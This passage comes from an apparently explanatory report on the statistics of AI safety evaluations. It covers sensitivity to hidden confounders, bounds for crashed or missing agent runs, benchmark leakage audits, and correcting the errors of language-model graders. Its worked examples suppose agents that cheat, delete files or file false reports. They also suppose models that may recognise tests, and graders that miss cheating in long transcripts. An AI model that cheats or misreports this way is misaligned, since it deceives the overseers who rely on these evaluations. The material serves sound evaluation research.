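If the company collected ten times as many informative pairs and the split stayed at 65 to 35, the breakdown value would rise from 1.29 to about 1.66. With a hundred times as many, it would be about 1.79. It cannot exceed 65/35, or 1.86, because a bias of that size would produce the split by itself. This ceiling is the design sensitivity, which Rosenbaum introduced in 2004 as a way to compare research designs. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) defines it precisely as the value of Γ below which the chance of rejecting "no effect" tends to one as the sample grows, and above which that chance tends to zero.

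A company with millions of sessions should therefore think about the ceiling before it collects more data. Pairing sessions that are more alike can raise the ceiling, and so can choosing a better test. *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) simulated 500 pairs with a true effect of 0.75 standard deviations. At the Γ in question, Wilcoxon's signed rank test, a standard choice for paired scores, had a 2% chance of rejecting "no effect", while the paper's adaptive test had an 87% chance.

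The usual analysis can also be too pessimistic. According to *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023), when the matching is inexact, the worst case may involve a pattern of hidden bias that contradicts the imbalance visible in the matched data. For evaluators who track several outcomes, such as deleted files and false reports, *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) finds that a single parameter may misstate how sensitive the conclusion is when confounding differs between outcomes.

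Analysts who weight sessions instead of pairing them can use the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. It compares a session's odds of exposure given the recorded variables and the hidden factor with its odds given the recorded variables alone, and limits the ratio of the two. Rosenbaum's Γ limits the ratio of the odds for two sessions with the same recorded variables. If each session's odds can differ by a factor of 1.3 from those the records imply, the odds for two such sessions can differ from each other by a factor of up to 1.69, so the same number allows more bias in Tan's model than in Rosenbaum's.

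### Regressions across public models

Some questions concern whole models instead of sessions, such as whether larger models misbehave more. Only a few laboratories can train large models to find out, but other researchers can regress the misbehaviour rates of public models on model size. The regression may omit a confounder, such as how much reinforcement learning on agent tasks each model received. Developers may give larger models more of this training, which may encourage cheating regardless of a model's size.

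The bias from an omitted variable is the product of two quantities, which Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call its impact and its imbalance: how much the outcome changes with the confounder, and how much the confounder differs with the exposure. Both depend on the units of a variable that nobody measured. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the formula in terms of partial R², the share of the remaining variation in one variable that another explains once the regression has accounted for the controls:

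|bias| = SE × √df × √[R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)].

R²_D is the share of the remaining variation in the exposure (size) that the confounder explains. R²_Y is the corresponding share for the outcome (misbehaviour), after accounting for size as well. SE is the standard error of the estimated slope, and df is the degrees of freedom, which is the number of models minus the number of regression coefficients.

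The robustness value, RV, is the partial R² that the confounder would need with both exposure and outcome to reduce the estimate to zero. Setting R²_Y = R²_D = RV and the bias equal to the estimate gives

RV²/(1 − RV) = f², so RV = ½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f = |t|/√df

and t is the estimate divided by its standard error.

In an invented regression on 40 public models that controls for release date and for whether each model reasons at length before answering, the misbehaviour rate rises by 6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, with a standard error of 2. Then t = 3, df = 36 and f = 0.5, so the robustness value (RV) is 39%. A confounder that explains less than 39% of the remaining variation in both size and misbehaviour cannot account for the whole slope. A much weaker confounder could make the slope statistically insignificant. Cinelli and Hazlett's adjusted RV puts that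 threshold at 14.5%, by subtracting the critical t-value, divided by √(df − 1), from f before applying the formula.

In Cinelli and Hazlett's example, a study of how injury in the Darfur conflict affected villagers' attitudes to peace, the robustness value is 13.9% for the estimate and 7.6% for its statistical significance. That regression had 783 degrees of freedom and a larger t-statistic, 4.18. The estimate's robustness depends on the share of variation that the exposure explains, so a small study can appear robust even when its estimate is very uncertain.

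Suppose instead that the slope were a reassuring 1 point, with the same standard error, and the danger threshold were 5 points. Bias would have to hide 4 points, or two standard errors, for the true slope to reach the threshold. Then f = 2/6, and the robustness value is 28%. But the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is just above 5 points, so the data don't rule out a slope at the danger threshold even without confounding.

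### Comparing the confounder with a measured variable

Benchmarking turns a judgement about relative importance, such as that reinforcement learning matters no more than release date does, into limits on the bias. People may be more willing to make that judgement than to say whether reinforcement learning explains 39% of the variation in any quantity, which few could do.

Assuming that the hidden variable has the same partial R² values as release date can understate the bias, even if the two variables are equally strong. Cinelli and Hazlett demonstrate this in a simulation with no true effect and a confounder exactly as strong as a measured variable. The regression estimate is 0.5, and adjusting it with this informal benchmark leaves 0.31 instead of zero. Part of the error arises because the exposure depends on both variables, so controlling for the exposure makes them appear related even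 when they are independent.

We can apply their corrected bounds to the 40 models. Suppose release date explains 20% of the remaining variation in size and 10% of the remaining variation in misbehaviour.

| Hidden confounder | Share of size explained | Share of misbehaviour explained | Slope left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as release date, informal benchmark | 20% | 10% | 4.1 points |
| As strong as release date, corrected bound | 25% | 18.5% | 3.0 points |
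| Twice as strong, corrected bound | 50% | 44% | −2.0 points |

A confounder no stronger than release date could halve the slope and reduce t to about 1.4. One twice as strong could reverse the slope's sign. In the Darfur study, a confounder three times as strong as gender would have left about a third of the estimate. Gender was a good benchmark because, within a village, the attackers knew little else about the people they targeted, and they singled out women for sexual violence.

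Benchmarks for AI models are usually weaker, partly because there are so few models. With 40 models, an observed partial R² of 10% is compatible with a true value anywhere from zero to about a third. The corrected bounds don't account for this uncertainty because they take the observed value as given.

Many public models are variants of a few base models, with much the same training data and safety training, so a sample of them carries less information than its size suggests. Suppose the 40 models carry only as much information as 10 independent ones. If f stays at 0.5, the robustness value of the estimate is still 39%, but df falls to 6 and t to 1.2, so the estimate is no longer statistically significant. Comparing models only within families controls for whatever the members of a family share, but it leaves fewer comparisons and does not account for differences within a family.

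Training choices also tend to change together. A developer who adopts a new architecture may change the data and the reinforcement learning in the same release. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2022) points out that several widely used methods assume the omitted variables are uncorrelated with the controls, which many researchers find implausible, and develops an alternative without that assumption. Cinelli and Hazlett's bounds concern only the part of the confounder that the controls do not explain. If reinforcement learning has grown steadily over time, "no stronger than release date" has to be a judgement about the remaining differences in reinforcement learning between models released at the same time, and few people have intuitions about those differences.

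Cinelli and Hazlett also warn that a weak benchmark makes any result look robust. Like VanderWeele and Ding, they set no cut-off, because a robustness value of 15% could be reassuring when researchers know how the exposure came about but worthless when they do not.

### Equal robustness, unequal bias

Two studies can have nearly the same robustness value but very different biases. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, simulated two studies with robustness values of 0.833 and 0.838. The first estimated an effect of 3.48 when the truth was 2.4, and the second estimated 3.32 when the truth was 3.0. The first study's bias was more than three times as large as the second's.

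Both simulated studies controlled for a proxy, an imperfect measurement of the real confounder. Dalal and colleagues show that, if the proxy and the exposure have no other common cause and the proxy does not itself affect the exposure, the bias is

γ × Var(ε) × b / V,

where γ is the effect of the confounder on the outcome, Var(ε) is the noise in the proxy, b is the slope of the exposure on the proxy, and V is the variation in the exposure that the proxy does not explain. Anyone with the data can calculate b/V. In the more biased study the exposure followed the confounder almost exactly, so after the adjustment most of the remaining variation in the exposure still came from the confounder.

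Release date is a proxy of this kind for the training practices of its time. If larger models are nearly always newer, a regression that controls for release date may still be badly biased, and the robustness value will not show this. In data on American smokers, Dalal and colleagues find that poverty predicted smoking much better in 2015–16 than in the early 1970s, and conclude that recent estimates of the harm from smoking are more sensitive to hidden confounding than older ones. This comparison requires both surveys to record poverty on the same scale, because the ratio b/V depends on the units of the proxy.

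Matching can have a similar problem. In the simulations in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*, balancing the measured variables made the hidden ones less balanced.

### What other designs have to assume

Researchers who cannot afford to train large models can use methods other than comparing public ones. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that each of these methods saves computing power but requires assumptions that are hard or impossible to test.

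| Design | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Observational: compare models that already exist | No common cause of the training choice and the outcome is left out; the data include every choice of interest; one model's training does not affect another's results; the average effect across families holds for the model in question |
| Proxy model: run the experiment on smaller models | The effect is the same at full scale, or changes with scale in a predictable way |
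| Proxy treatment or outcome: fine-tune instead of retraining, or use a cheaper test | The substitute has the same effect, or measures the same thing, as the original |
| Single run: compare documents that one model did and did not train on | Training on one document does not affect how the model handles another; the two sets of documents are comparable, or would have followed parallel trends |

Γ and the robustness value address only the assumption about common causes. König and colleagues' main example of a common cause is calendar time. Newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, perhaps because of better architectures, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble the benchmarks. Selective publication is a separate problem. Some laboratories test many private variants and release the best score, which makes their training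 methods look better than they are. In a safety study, developers might similarly hold back the models that misbehave most, and the public models would then give a distorted picture even if researchers had recorded every training choice.

The assumption that models do not affect one another is also doubtful, since developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs. Pooling model families to get a larger sample can hide real differences between them, because the effect of one training choice may depend on the others.

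A controlled experiment on small models removes the confounding, but researchers must then extrapolate the results to larger models. This sometimes works very well. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. In other cases, conclusions about which data to use changed when researchers altered other training settings. Researchers also cannot use small models to study a behaviour that appears only above a certain scale, which matters for safety if, for example, only capable models can tell that they are being tested. Using fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining can also distort results. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same data several times to stand in for pretraining that passes over the data once, and this tends to overstate how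 much private information the model would leak.

### Why the three numbers have no common scale

| Measure | Comparison it suits | Meaning of the number | Value when no bias is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ | Matched pairs | Ratio of two matched units' odds of exposure | 1 |
| Robustness value | Linear regression | Share of the remaining variation in both exposure and outcome that the confounder explains | 0% |
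| E-value | Risk ratio | Risk ratio linking the confounder to both exposure and outcome | 1 |

In the memory example, a Γ of 1.86 would fully explain the 65–35 split among the 100 informative pairs. If violations are rare, the same split implies a risk ratio of about 1.86 and an E-value of 3.1. The two values differ because Γ places no limit on how strongly the hidden confounder is linked to the outcome, while the E-value assumes that its links to treatment and outcome are equally strong.

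Unlike the other two measures, the robustness value depends on how many pairs agreed. If the 100 informative pairs came from 1,000 matched pairs, a regression that compares sessions within pairs has a robustness value of about 9%. If they came from 10,000, it is about 3%. Violations are rarer in the larger set, and even a factor that greatly raises the odds of a rare event explains little of the variation in whether it happens. The regression on 40 models had a robustness value of 39% partly because each model's misbehaviour rate is an average over many runs. Averaging removes most of the random variation, which makes it easier for any single factor to explain a large share of what is left. So 39% for models is not necessarily more reassuring than 9% for sessions.

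### Why not randomise?

The company would not need Γ if it switched memory on for a random half of new sessions, or replayed stored tasks with and without memory. In replays, though, users can't react to what the agent does. A live trial may be too slow for very rare violations, and the company may not want to withhold a feature it believes protects people. Randomisation is not possible for incidents that have already happened, or for outside researchers who can see the logs but do not control the product.

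Training history is harder still. König and colleagues note that developers make some decisions at a scale where they can train a model only once. Nobody can retrain 40 public models with randomly assigned sizes, and many developers do not disclose what went into training their models.

Researchers can sometimes randomise within a single training run. Privacy researchers, for example, create artificial pieces of data called "canaries", randomly include some in training and leave out the rest, and check whether the model treats the two groups differently. With some methods the canaries reduce the model's accuracy by up to 5%, and with others hardly at all. Because the included canaries all train the same model, one may affect the result for another. Researchers can use canaries to measure how much a model memorises, but not to show whether a larger model would have cheated more, because model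 size does not vary within a run.

For questions like that, König and colleagues recommend using several study designs in parallel where possible. If misbehaviour rises with size in both an experiment on small models and a regression across large public ones, a critic has to argue that the experimental result doesn't extrapolate to larger models and that a hidden confounder explains the regression result.

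## What can be concluded when outcomes are missing or test items have leaked?

Randomisation removes confounding, but it can't recover the result of a run that crashed or show whether a model had already seen the test questions. Econometricians approach both problems through partial identification, which means working out the range of answers that the data allow instead of adding assumptions until only one answer is left. The economist Charles Manski began developing the approach systematically in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes an early example in which a researcher wants to know how likely homeless people are to have a home six months later but can find only some of them again.

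### Starting from no assumptions

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 1,000 times (the numbers are invented). Eighty runs crash, time out or end up excluded, and 12 of the other 920 contain a violation. The observed rate is 12/920, or 1.3%, and the danger threshold is 2%. The rate over all 1,000 runs is a weighted average:

overall rate = 0.92 × 1.3% + 0.08 × m,

where m is the violation rate among the missing runs. The evaluator knows everything in this formula except m. If none of the missing runs contained a violation, the overall rate is 1.2%, and if all of them did, it is 9.2%. The range between these worst-case bounds is the identified set, which contains every value compatible with the data and the stated assumptions before sampling error. As Molinari proves, the data alone cannot justify a narrower range, because some pattern of missing outcomes would produce each end. Its width is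 always the share of runs that are missing, here 8 percentage points.

An evaluator who reports 1.3% is assuming that m is also 1.3%. The finished runs cannot refute this assumption, because it concerns only outcomes that nobody saw. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) formulates a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which states that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. He therefore starts with no assumptions about the missing outcomes and then asks how much each added assumption narrows the range.

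| Assumption about the 80 missing runs | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% to 9.2% |
| Violations at least as common as in finished runs | 1.3% to 9.2% |
| At least as common, and at most ten times as common | 1.3% to 2.2% |
| At least as common, and at most five times as common | 1.3% to 1.7% |
| At least as common, and at most twice as common | 1.3% to 1.4% |
| Exactly as common | 1.3% |

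The second row adds a monotonicity assumption, that misbehaviour is at least as common in missing runs as in finished ones, without specifying how much more common. This is plausible here because misbehaviour can crash a run, but it raises only the lower end of the range, so it does not support a reassuring claim, which depends on the upper end. The opposite assumption, that missing runs are no worse than finished ones, would reduce the range to 1.2% to 1.3%, but only by assuming that the main worry is unfounded.

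The cap on the multiple narrows the range. Molinari notes that sensitivity analysis works in the other direction, starting from a single answer and relaxing the more doubtful assumptions, but here both approaches lead to the same breakdown value. The overall rate reaches 2% if 8 of the 80 missing runs contained violations, which is a rate of 10% among the missing runs, or about 7.7 times the observed rate.

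To judge whether a multiple of 7.7 is plausible, the evaluator needs to know why the runs are missing. Suppose a network outage unrelated to the agent's behaviour stopped 60 of them. Those 60 should resemble the finished runs. With no assumption about the other 20, the overall rate is between 1.3% and 3.3%, and it reaches 2% only if more than a third of the 20 contain violations. Runs that a person excluded after reading the output deserve more suspicion. The evaluator could also look for the records of the missing runs. If at least 73 of the 80 had no violations, the upper bound would fall below 2% without any assumption about the rest.

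A common shortcut is imputation, in which software fills each gap with a value drawn from similar complete cases. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, calls its appeal "the allure of making stuff up". Filling the 80 gaps with outcomes drawn from the other 920 runs would make the dataset look complete and give a rate of about 1.3%, but only by assuming that the missing runs had the same rate as the observed ones. The US Census Bureau fills gaps in its housing survey by copying answers from similar households, and admits that it does not know how close the copies are to the truth.

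### The identified set and the confidence interval

The range from 1.2% to 9.2% does not account for sampling variation. If we treat the 1,000 runs as a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the whole identified set extends from 0.5% to 11.0%.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that a researcher may only need an interval that contains the true rate 95% of the time. Such an interval can be shorter, because the true rate can't be close to both ends of a wide set. If it is near 9.2%, the interval's lower limit will almost certainly be below it, so the researcher can use the whole 5% allowance for error at the upper end. Likewise, if it is near 1.2%, the whole allowance can go to the lower end. Each end then needs a margin of 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 0.6% to 10.7%.

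When very few runs are missing, the two ends of the set nearly coincide and the true rate can be close to both. An interval extending 1.645 standard errors beyond each end would then contain the true rate only about 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore increase the margin towards 1.96 standard errors as the set narrows. *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) later found that their general result relied on an unstated assumption about a quantity that the researcher has to estimate, and proposed an alternative interval.

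More runs would shrink either interval towards the identified set (1.2% to 9.2%), but not inside it. Narrowing the set itself requires a different kind of data, such as results from an experiment that loses fewer runs.

Accounting for sampling error also lowers the breakdown value, so the figure of 7.7 is too high for an evaluator who wants 95% confidence. With only 12 violations in 920 finished runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the violation rate is about 2.1%, so the evaluator could not claim a rate below 2% with that confidence even if no runs were missing. With ten times as many runs in the same proportions, the limit would be about 1.5%, and the violation rate in the missing runs would have to be nearly six times the observed rate to overturn the claim.

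### Using a proxy for the missing outcomes

When an outcome is missing, other data often contain some information about it. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) studies customers who talk to a service agent but never submit a rating. A language model reads each conversation and estimates how satisfied the customer was. The estimate need not be accurate, but the main assumption is that, among customers with the same true satisfaction and the same recorded characteristics, it is unrelated to whether a customer left a rating. In experiments that combined real dialogues with simulated elements, using these estimates narrowed the identified sets (the ranges of values consistent with the data and assumptions) by about 89%.

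Applied to the invented case, suppose a language model reads all 1,000 transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Among the finished runs it flags 9 of the 12 violations (75%) and 5% of the rest. Among the missing runs it flags 8 of 80, or 10%. If it flags violations and harmless runs at the same rates in both groups, then

10% = 75% × m + 5% × (1 − m), so m ≈ 7%,

and the overall rate is about 1.8%. The estimate is imprecise, since 8 flags would also be unsurprising if the underlying flag rate were 15%, which would put the overall rate at 2.3%. The assumption is also doubtful for crashed runs. A transcript that stops halfway gives the reader less to flag, so violations would be harder to spot in exactly the runs where they matter. The method suits runs that finished but lost their final label.

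### When nobody knows which observations are bad

With missing outcomes, the evaluator at least knows which runs are the problem. When test questions leak, people outside the developer may have no idea which answers the leak affected. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, assume only that at most a share λ of the observations comes from some other distribution. With an observed rate Q, they derive two ranges for the true rate, each cut off at 0% and 100%:

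- Contaminated data, where an observation's chance of being bad is unrelated to its true value: (Q − λ)/(1 − λ) to Q/(1 − λ).
- Corrupted data, where bad observations can be of any kind: Q − λ to Q + λ.

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), the published version of this work, with the first formal definition of a breakdown point in this sense. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives the same kind of bounds for errors by automated graders.

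The two ranges can differ greatly for a safety test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2 of 200 published prompts, a rate of 1%, and up to 20 of the prompts may have leaked into its training. If the leaked prompts are typical, the true rate is at most 1.1%, which assumes that both failures were among the 180 clean prompts. If the leaked prompts could be of any kind, the true rate could be as high as 11%, because the model might have failed on all 20 of them without the leak. With a danger threshold of 2%, the breakdown value is a leaked share of 50% under the first assumption and 1%, or two prompts, under the second. The second assumption is often safer, because a developer who trains on published prompts might well concentrate on those its model had failed.

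### Which way leakage biases a test

Leaked answers normally raise the score on a capability test, so *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises treating results on public benchmarks as an upper bound. If a model solves 40% of a public hacking benchmark and up to 20% of the tasks may have leaked, its score on the full benchmark without the leak would be between 20% and 40%. Leakage could make a weak model look dangerous, but it cannot overturn a conclusion that this model falls below a danger threshold of 50%. The score may still be too low for other reasons, such as poor elicitation.

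Leakage probably biases tests of refusal or honesty in the opposite direction. If training includes the test prompts along with the correct behaviour, the model can pass those items without behaving better elsewhere, so the measured violation rate will be too low. This direction is less certain than for capability tests, since a model might also learn misbehaviour from published transcripts of other models misbehaving. But because leakage is more likely to make a model look safer than it is, it weakens a claim that a model behaves well more than a claim that it lacks an ability.

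*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that agentic tests can be contaminated at inference time, while the model is taking the test, and that surveys omit this when they define contamination as overlap between training and test data. For instance, an agent that can search the web may find the answers there. Any estimate of λ has to include such cases.

### CleanScore: measuring the effect of a leak from outside

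*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, September 2026) proposed a way to estimate, without access to the training data, how far leakage raises a score. The audit is black-box because its estimator needs only a record of which answers were right. Each public question gets two new versions with the same facts and the same answer. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the new versions change the names and sentence structure but keep the numbers. For ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, they reword the question and keep the answer options. The public-form advantage, Δ, is the model's accuracy on the original wording minus its average accuracy on the new versions.

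A positive Δ might only mean that the new versions are slightly harder. To estimate this effect, Opoku and Banahene use negative controls, which are comparisons where the suspected cause cannot be at work. They wrote 60 maths and 40 science questions that had never been public, gave each a first version and two rewrites, and measured the same gap. They then assume that the gap rewording alone would cause on the public benchmark differs from the gap on the controls by at most ρ, which they call the transport radius. If Δ lies between L and U and the control gap between L′ and U′, the effect of exposure lies between

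L − U′ − ρ and U − L′ + ρ.

Here ρ is the sensitivity parameter, and Opoku and Banahene fixed its grid of values in advance. They also simulated what happens when ρ is too small. When the actual mismatch was 5 percentage points, intervals that assumed no mismatch contained the true effect only 44.5% of the time. Coverage rose to 93% with ρ set to 2.5 points, and to nearly 100% with ρ set to the correct value.

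A placebo-label check tests the scoring software by randomly labeling one of the three versions of each control question "original". Averaged over all possible labels, the gap must be exactly zero, because each version counts once as the original and twice, at half weight, as a rewrite. The average was zero for every model. The check would not detect a difference in difficulty between the real public questions and the new versions.

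To see whether the audit detects a leak that is really there, Opoku and Banahene trained two small models, from the Qwen and SmolLM2 families, on four mixtures of data:

- unrelated instructions
- arithmetic practice without any of the audited questions
- the same practice plus the public wording of half of the 120 audited questions
- the same practice plus the new versions of that half

They trained each model ten times on each mixture. Compared with arithmetic practice alone, adding the public wording raised the public-form advantage by 2.0 points in SmolLM2 (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4) and by 4.3 points in Qwen (−1.8 to 10.4). Adding the new versions had no clear effect on that advantage in either model. The audit therefore detected the leak in one of the two model families. The result was inconclusive for Qwen, the model they had originally registered for the experiment.

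The main audit covered five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 200 questions from each benchmark. The ten estimates of Δ ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and every interval included zero. Four of the intervals had an upper end of about 5 points or less, and the highest upper end among the ten was 21 points.

Opoku and Banahene had decided to report an advantage only if both the interval for Δ and the sensitivity interval with ρ set to 2 points excluded zero. In simulations, this rule almost never gave a false alarm when their assumption about ρ held, but it detected a planted advantage of 10 points in only 5% of maths audits and 11% of science audits. The interval for Δ alone detected it at least 96% of the time, but that interval cannot show whether an advantage comes from exposure or from a harder rewrite. With 200 control questions, the rule detected the planted advantage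 in only 13% of maths audits and 36% of science audits. Also auditing 800 questions raised these rates to 58% and 87%. Opoku and Banahene recommend using at least as many control questions as audited questions.

The most important finding came from a further experiment in which researchers deliberately trained four models on the public wording of 100 maths questions, then compared the change in accuracy on those questions with the change on 100 questions they had not leaked.

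| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on rewordings the model never saw | Gap visible to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 points | 15.4 points | 8.9 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 points | 4.0 points | 8.5 points |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 points | 36.1 points | 9.9 points |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 points | 21.3 points | −3.3 points |
| Average | 25.2 points | 19.2 points | 6.0 points |

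On average, about 76% of the gain (95% interval 50% to 113%) carried over to the new wording, and the audit cannot detect that part. In a similar experiment on ARC, a leak raised accuracy by 49 points but left a visible gap of −2 points, because the rewritten questions kept the same answer options, including the memorised answer.

These results make the main audit less reassuring. If the audit detects only 24% of the effect, an upper limit of 5 points on the visible gap allows a total effect of about 21 points. That figure is recalculated from the average estimate that the audit misses 76% of the effect. At the upper end of that estimate's interval, the audit sets no limit on the total effect. The models were small and the leaks were heavy and deliberate, so the share missed may be different in a frontier model whose training data included a question once among trillions of words.

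An evaluator could adapt the design to a refusal test by rewording the harmful requests. Leakage would then appear as fewer violations on the public wording. Carry-over would mean something different in this test, because a model that refuses a reworded request as well as the original is behaving as intended, at least for that request. The greater worry is that the improvement may not extend to harmful requests on other subjects, which a test of rewordings would not reveal.

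### Are worst-case bounds too wide to help?

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, writes that partial identification provokes strong reactions mainly because weak assumptions generally produce a range, while many scientists stick to reporting a single estimate. This objection is especially strong in safety work, where the harms are often rare. To show without assumptions that an agent misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, an evaluator has to lose fewer than 1 run in 1,000. This is hard with software that crashes and times out, and an evaluator who loses more than that will get an upper bound above the threshold even if no finished run contains a violation.

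Manski replies that weaker assumptions lead to conclusions more people can accept. He says that an exact figure based on unsupported assumptions conveys "incredible certitude". In the invented case, a critic and a defender of the agent can both accept 1.2% to 9.2%. If the defender insists on 1.3%, the width of the range shows how much of that precision came from the assumption about missing runs.

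This is a good reason to publish the bounds, but they don't determine whether a company should release the agent. A range doesn't show whether it is more likely that all 80 missing runs contained violations or that one did. The breakdown value is more useful for the decision, because the company can ask whether 8 of the 80 could plausibly have contained violations and then investigate the missing runs.

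The CleanScore audit also had missing data. A limit on answer length cut off between 11% and 41% of the maths answers, depending on the model. For OLMo-2-7B, the public-form advantage could be anywhere from −24.5 to +25.8 points, depending on which cut-off answers were counted as right. Opoku and Banahene judged such bounds "too wide to settle anything" and reran the test with a longer limit. At most 2% of answers were then cut off, and there was still no sign of an advantage. The missing answers had greatly affected the score, though not the comparison between wordings. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 71% to 93%, partly because the rerun also accepted another answer format.

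AI evaluators can often rerun a test in this way, whereas Manski's researcher could not find the homeless people who had disappeared. In the maths audit, the models always chose the most probable next word, so a longer limit let essentially the same answer continue. But repeating a crashed run does not always recover its outcome, because agents usually behave somewhat differently each time. If a run crashes whenever the agent deletes a file it needs, repeating the task until a run finishes will keep only runs in which the agent left the file alone. The evaluator has to save the agent's actions up to the crash, or change the test environment so that deleting the file no longer ends the run.

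## How far can an automated grader's errors change the result?

Even when every run finishes, the grader can mislabel the outcome. Language models grade most safety evaluations because having people read thousands of transcripts would be too slow and expensive. The earlier calculation for Gray Swan's 0.8% assumed a grader that misses some cheating but never flags an honest run as cheating. Real graders make both errors, which push the measured rate in opposite directions.

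### Correcting for known error rates

Let θ be the true share of outputs that contain a violation, and w the share that the grader flags. TPR and TNR are its true-positive and true-negative rates. The flags are a mixture of real violations and false alarms:

w = θ × TPR + (1 − θ)(1 − TNR).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (w + TNR − 1) / J, where J = TPR + TNR − 1.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags violations and harmless outputs at the same rate. The formula divides by J, so a poor grader magnifies any error in the other quantities.

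*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, includes the human labels that such a correction needs. People and a model judge labelled the same 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 that people called unsafe (a TPR of 98.4%), but also 43 of the 314 that people called safe (a TNR of 86.3%). The paper concludes that its reported attack success rates are upper bounds, which is reasonable if the judge makes errors at similar rates throughout the evaluation.

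The same judge would be a poor tool for showing that violations are rare. Suppose it flagged 14% of the outputs in a hypothetical test. The corrected violation rate would be only 0.4%, because the judge's 13.7% false-alarm rate would account for nearly all the flags. But if the false-alarm rate were really 12.3%, the true violation rate would be 2%. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate, estimated from 314 safe responses, runs from about 10% to 18%, so the corrected figure cannot support a claim that the violation rate is below 2%.

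### Error rates that do not carry over

More human labels would shrink that interval. They would not help if the grader makes errors at different rates on the outputs being tested than on the ones people labelled. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out the resulting bias. Write TPR₀, TNR₀ and J₀ for the rates in the calibration sample, where people supplied the labels, and TPR* and TNR* for the rates on the target agent's runs. Putting the target's flagged share into the correction and subtracting θ leaves

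bias = [θ(TPR* − TPR₀) + (1 − θ)(TNR₀ − TNR*)] / J₀.

When violations are rare, 1 − θ is close to 1, so a TNR that is one point off moves the estimate by at least a point. A one-point change in TPR hardly matters, but TPR can change by far more than that. Ameur and colleagues quote, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs with expert labels. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but 18%, 36% and 48% in the longest third. Longer runs may differ in other ways, so length alone may not explain the drop. When each agent's success rate was corrected using error rates from the other agents, the results were off by between −18.6 and +9.7 points.

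These judges were assessing success, but a grader used to detect cheating could have the same trouble with long transcripts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cheats in 3% of its runs. The grader raises no false alarms, but it catches 85% of cheating in the short runs used for calibration and only 40% in the agent's own longer runs. The grader therefore flags 1.2% of the agent's runs, and correcting for the 85% catch rate raises the estimate to 1.4%. An evaluator with a danger threshold of 2% would pass the agent. More capable agents may attempt longer tasks, in which case this bias would favour them.

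Comparisons between models are even more fragile, because the ranking of two models reverses if the grader's bias favours the worse one by more than the true difference between them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the new version of a system has a true pass rate of 65% and the old version 63%. If the judge recognises 87% of the new version's passes and 90% of the old version's, the true improvement of 2 points is measured as a loss of a quarter of a point.

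Correction can even make such an error worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but widened the interval to −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models.

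Red-teaming produces especially unusual outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four safety judges matched human labels on attack outputs only slightly better than chance on average. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on another's. However, people labelled only outputs that a further judge had already flagged. The study therefore supports its conclusion that false alarms inflate attack success rates, but it cannot show how many successful attacks the judges missed, which is the number a reassuring claim about safety depends on.

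### Why agreement between graders is not enough

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* proves that, without human labels, graders' answers alone place no limits on the true violation rate, however many graders or prompts there are. Suppose ten graders each read 1,000 transcripts. If they respond to some feature unrelated to violations, such as an alarming tone, the observed votes, including any unanimous ones, are compatible with any violation rate from 0% to 100%. Assuming that violations attract at least as many flags as harmless outputs does not help, because the two could still attract equally many.

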